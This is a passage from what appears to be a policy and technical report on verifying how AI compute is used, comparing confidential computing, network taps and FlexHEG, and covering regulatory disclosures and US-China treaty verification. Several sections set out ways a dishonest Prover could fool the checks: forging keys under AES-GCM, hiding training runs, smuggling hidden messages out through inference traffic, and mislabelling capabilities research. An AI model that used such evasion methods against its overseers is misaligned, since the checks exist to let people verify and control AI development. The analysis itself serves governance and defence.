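| How soon? | On sale for single racks | 2–4 years if easy to add; 3.7–7.9 if built in | Weeks or months to install is the goal, once developed | 5.5–8 years if built in |
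| Extra cost | Little beyond the price of the chips | Goal of 1–2% in typical cases | Goal of under 10%, ideally under 1% | Small in chip area |
| Effect on speed | 1–7.5% slower for inference | Unmeasured | Little for boundary taps; memory wipes interrupt work | None until a licence expires |
| Main risk of abuse | The maker revokes an honest Prover's keys | Low for verification; high if it also enforces rules | The Verifier steals secrets | The authority shuts down chips for political reasons |

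The strongest argument for confidential computing is that it already has paying customers, whose demand should keep the technology improving even if governments never agree on a treaty. It is also the only one of these designs that measures the software directly. A tap only records data, so the Verifier has to work out afterwards which program could have produced it.

Purpose-built hardware has the advantage of being simpler than an AI chip, whose designers have to weigh security against speed. A tap only has to copy and hash data, so its designers can leave out everything else, including software that could be hacked. But purpose-built hardware has few obvious customers besides governments, although AI companies may pay for sealed enclosures to protect their models.

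Purpose-built hardware is also much cheaper to replace if somebody finds an unfixable flaw. Cankaya's goal is a tap system that costs less than 1% as much as the equipment it monitors. Replacing a system that met this goal would cost at most about \$3 million, compared with \$300 million for the example cluster's GPUs.

FlexHEG has some of the difficulties of both, since it needs a chip that both sides trust, a new kind of enclosure and the cooperation of chip makers or data-centre operators. But it could develop gradually out of confidential computing. Petrie and colleagues imagine an early version that uses GPUs' existing security features, with a special network card acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server.

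### When encryption gets in the way

Confidential computing can make network taps less useful, because the Verifier can't read traffic sampled from an encrypted link until the Prover supplies the key.

The Prover could hand over the key inside the sealed room, but the Verifier needs to know that it is the right one. AES-GCM, a common method for encrypting such links, doesn't guarantee that a message will pass its authentication check with only one key. A dishonest Prover could prepare messages that pass with two different keys, and later hand over the second key so that forbidden data decrypts to something that looks like noise. To prevent this, the Prover should commit to each key when the link starts.

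The Prover can disclose encryption keys most easily at the cluster's boundary, where its own software usually does the encryption and can save the keys. Inside the cluster, the chips may create keys that they never release, so the Prover might need NVIDIA's help to disclose them. This is another reason to put the taps at the boundary.

A FlexHEG guarantee processor on a network card would need to read a GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks other devices from doing so. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to relax this restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

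### How much protection a combination gives

If the two sides solve the key problem, attestation and taps complement each other. Attestation identifies the program, and the taps record the data that went in and the checkpoints that came out. A Prover who forged the attestation would still have to produce traffic consistent with the declared program. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat on-chip security and network taps as two largely independent layers of verification.

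They are less independent if the same guards protect both. Suppose a Prover has a 20% chance of fooling the attestation and a 20% chance of fooling the taps. If the two are independent, its chance of fooling both is 4%. But suppose it also has a 10% chance of corrupting the guards, which would let it tamper with everything. Its total chance of success is then

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20 \times 0.20 = 13.6\%$$

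Adding a third device that the Prover also has a 20% chance of fooling would only reduce this to 10.7%. Halving the chance of corrupting the guards instead would reduce it to 8.8%.

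## Which claims would satisfy regulators, and which treaty partners?

How much evidence a Verifier needs depends on what it can do when it has doubts. A regulator with legal powers to investigate and fine a company might accept a 13.6% chance that a Prover can fool both the attestation and the taps. A rival state without those powers may find the same chance far too high.

### What developers already have to report

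The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep a file on how they trained each model. The file must describe the training methods, the origin of the data, the compute and time used, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can demand the file and fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading information. It can also ask for the source code when it evaluates a model.

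California's SB 53 covers much less of the training. It applies to developers that use enough compute, but they don't have to report the amount. The largest developers must publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and all covered developers must report serious incidents. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to \$1 million, or about 0.3% of the price of the example cluster's GPUs. Congress hasn't passed a comparable law.

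Neither law requires attestation, but a developer could offer attested records under the AI Act. The Act lets a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission would have to decide whether the records were adequate.

Signed records wouldn't fix problems in the rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities about what to count could become loopholes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that rules based on training compute are incomplete because models increasingly gain capability from compute used while they are in use. Even a flawless certificate for a 90-day training run would not cover that compute.

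### What a signature adds to an audit

An auditor can check a compute figure today by comparing the cluster's job logs with electricity bills, chip purchases and what the engineers say. But the company controls the logs and can edit them.

The company could partly fix this without special hardware by sending the auditor a hash of its job database every night. The hash would expose later edits, but not entries that were false from the start. Attestation also makes it harder to enter false records, provided that approved software on the chips writes the entries. For a regulator that can put engineers under oath, the nightly hash may provide much of the benefit of attestation at almost no cost.

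Confidential computing has a clearer advantage when the auditor needs to examine something secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that outside evaluators can usually only ask a model questions, without access to its weights or training data. Tests inside a TEE could examine both. Harack thinks today's technology is probably good enough for commercial models, and that developers could save money by using the same system to show compliance with company standards, domestic law and international agreements.

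A TEE can prove only that a particular test found no dangerous knowledge in the training data, so Harack's suggestion that developers could credibly show the data contains none is too strong. A regulator can accept this limitation more easily than a treaty partner can, because the regulator can order another test when it becomes suspicious.

### Disclosing where the compute goes

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, which it calls pacing. The disclosures would support nearly any pacing rule, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute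 to break the rule.

The auditors would check that the company used the compute they can see in the way it claimed, and that it had no other compute. A workload certificate could help with the first check. The second is the completeness problem applied to a whole company.

A companion proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), sets out what companies would log. Every entry would include the GPU-hours, the chip type and the time. The last column below shows where an attested cluster could help.

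| Workload | What else the company logs | What an attested cluster could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents the work started | Chip time; hashes of the code and data |
| Serving customers | Account, model, number of tokens, and whether the output is used in training | Hash of the model; number of tokens |
| The company's own use of its models | Account, model, number of tokens, and any research jobs launched | The same |
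| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the workload under monitoring | Evidence that the monitor was loaded |

Companies would also keep transcripts of conversations, except where they have promised not to retain them. In those cases, a TEE could classify a conversation as customer service or AI research, sign the label and delete the text.

The company would next convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity sat idle. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they advance the models' capabilities. A job that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another 2% for customer conversations that it later trains on.

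The company might publish the result every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects that it says don't advance capabilities. It would choose the projects at random, weighted by compute. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project. If only 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%, rising above 99.9% over a year of fresh samples. Readers would still have to recognise that a project was mislabelled from the company's own description.

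Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have a significant incentive to cheat, but nobody has tested that figure on a real company.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a summary of the same proposal, suggest limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which is well over the limit but far below the 66% it started from. In the example cluster's 90-day run, a 6% error would be about $1.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly twice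 the treaty draft's limit.

Attested clusters would mainly make the logs more reliable. They would do much less about two of the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen, in which a company uses someone else's compute or labels capabilities research as something else. A certificate can identify the program and the dataset, but somebody still has to judge the experiment's purpose. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly deny both practices in their disclosures, so that a company would have to lie to cheat. The disclosures would begin in the frameworks that SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to a channel with greater liability, such as financial reports.

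### Which of Amodei's measures would need such records?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to pace development.

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators could work without attestation, since an evaluator with an employee's access can read the logs and talk to the engineers. Testing would benefit from a hash that links the tested model to the one in use.

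The speed limit depends much more on records. It would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a similar rule could work. The waiting period starts when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, and the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ends.

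Filing the hash is easy, but showing that nobody used the model early is harder. Workload certificates would help if every inference job recorded the hash of the weights it loaded. The auditor should check every job against a list of models that have finished their wait, and treat any other hash as a possible violation. Searching for the hashes of models that are still waiting would be easy to evade, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

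Lifland points out that auditors would also have to account for all the company's compute, and make sure that models released to customers weren't doing research that the company then brought back in-house. The power to block a risky training run also depends on accounting for all the compute, because a developer blocked on one cluster might start the run on another.

### When the Verifier is a rival state

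Harack doubts that confidential computing in its present form would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A treaty partner would therefore need different evidence for the same claims:

| Claim | What could satisfy a regulator | What a rival state would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| The run stayed below a limit | Attested chip-hours and an audit of the code | A ceiling based on chips that its own inspectors have counted |
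| The tested model came from this run | Matching hashes, signed by a TEE | Hashes recorded by its own taps, and re-runs of sample segments |
| The data excluded certain documents | A signed test result from the developer's TEE | A test at a neutral site, on data that matches earlier commitments |
| No other chips contributed | Accounts, cloud bills and staff testimony | A chip register, inspections and its own intelligence |

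The US and Chinese presidents agreed at their May 2026 summit to hold talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could easily disrupt them.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. Its twelve authors include Americans, Chinese and others. The paper recommends turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

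Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based respectively on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Inspectors would presumably belong to the first and zero-knowledge proofs to the second, while attested clusters and network taps seem to fit the third. They are cautious about all three, noting that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing with governments and industry. They also want both countries to trust the research, which makes sense given how hard it is to trust hardware from a rival country.

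*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a precedent for such joint work. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators couldn't wait that long, so Daley suggests short cycles of testing that might begin unofficially.

The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban suggest that we shouldn't expect technology to settle what counts as enough evidence. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to detect secret tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell a test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, not the result of a scientific calculation. That year's treaty didn't cover underground tests, partly because of this dispute.

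Daley considers a modest agreement in which both countries must declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring. Each would get a warning of what the other was building, but neither would have to stop. To give that warning, the evidence has to arrive during the run. At 40% of peak, the example cluster would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP after 29 days. A report at the end of the run would arrive 61 days after that, when the Prover might already have copied the finished model. Daily certificates would be much more useful, though only for a run on chips the Verifier already knows about.

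Some supporters of a slowdown think it wouldn't require new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to company data, staff and buildings could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. This seems plausible for known data centres, but each government would have to let its rival's inspectors question the engineers who know its most valuable secrets.

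### Verify inference only, or training too?

A treaty could avoid the hardest technical problems by temporarily banning all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models, which could support a global pause on training. Training verification would check that each run followed agreed rules, such as a compute limit, so some training could continue.

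Inference is easier than training to check by re-running samples, because the weights don't change during inference, whereas each training step depends on the one before it. Cryptographic proofs may also help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on proving that a particular model produced a particular response. But such a proof doesn't cover what the chips do between responses, so the Verifier also has to prevent hidden training.

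*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several measures, including wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a new checkpoint disappears before anyone can move it, and recomputing enough of the output to limit hidden messages to under 0.01% of the traffic. If the example cluster sends out 1 terabyte of answers a day, hidden messages could total at most 100 megabytes a day, or about 25 million tokens. At that rate, smuggling out a trillion tokens of practice answers for reinforcement learning would take more than a century.

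The essay argues that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, not counting rapid research by AI, which may be a large exclusion. The memory wipes are also far from ready. In an initial test by Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. Keeping the solid-state drives outside the racks might solve part of this.

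Supporters of starting with inference also argue that it would make a pause less disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down, and that verification would let them reopen. Customers could then keep using existing models. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's long-term plan, would verify inference first and training later.

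Lui doesn't oppose work on inference-only verification, but cautions against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to it. If governments reject a pause, tools that can only enforce a pause won't help them much. Amodei, for instance, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. What to verify therefore depends partly on which policy a government wants.

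Inference-only verification may also be less secure than it sounds. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Daley notes that models can gain new abilities from more computation at inference, without a new training run, so even perfect verification wouldn't stop progress completely.

Neither side of this dispute gives much reason to rely on attested training clusters in a treaty soon. Under a pause, there would be no training to certify, and the clusters' certificates aren't yet strong enough for states that expect each other to cheat to let training continue. The clusters would be more useful to a domestic regulator that wants to slow training without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with domestic rules and then trying to extend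 them internationally. That would give developers and auditors experience with the equipment before a rival state had to rely on it.

### What it would cost the Prover

Even a narrow set of certificates can reveal secrets. Daley points out that a series of summary reports could expose how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, and analyse them again years later with better AI.

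Daley thinks this could undermine an agreement. A state that fears spying will release less data, so its partner will have more doubts and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets the Verifier learn more from the same data. Daley proposes measuring what each mechanism reveals beyond its intended answer, including after repeated questions. For the example cluster, this might mean releasing only a signed statement that the run was below the limit, and keeping the chip list and daily totals as commitments unless a dispute arose.

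Dean and Larsen's disclosures would also be public, so competitors could see what share of its compute a company spends on research. Signed records could help people suing the company. Amodei says that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect a company from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against creating detailed, permanent records until a law requires them.

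Lost computing time could cost more than the monitoring equipment. To make up for a 5% slowdown, the example cluster's owner would need about 526 more GPUs, worth nearly \$16 million, while the target cost for a tap system is about \$3 million. Re-runs would also require engineers to test each new version of the training software for repeatability or keep using the old one.

Governments could also abuse their verification powers. A government that can block risky training could block a company it dislikes and refuse to publish its reasons. Officials with access to detailed logs could pass a company's plans to a favoured competitor. A TEE that releases only agreed answers would limit what officials learn, but protecting companies from an unfair ban would require courts or another independent appeals process. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors could make repeated accusations to gain access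 to military sites. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that compute is already contested because some countries restrict exports of the hardware, so a state might suspect that a chip register would help its rivals enforce those restrictions.

Nobody has settled who would pay. A domestic regulator could require developers to hire auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, but an auditor who depends on the developer for business has a reason to be lenient. Lifland would like the government to support the audits. In a treaty, each side would probably buy its own monitoring equipment, while the Prover would lose computing time. Harack and colleagues argue that research done now could reduce the costs and security concerns before they have to be negotiated.
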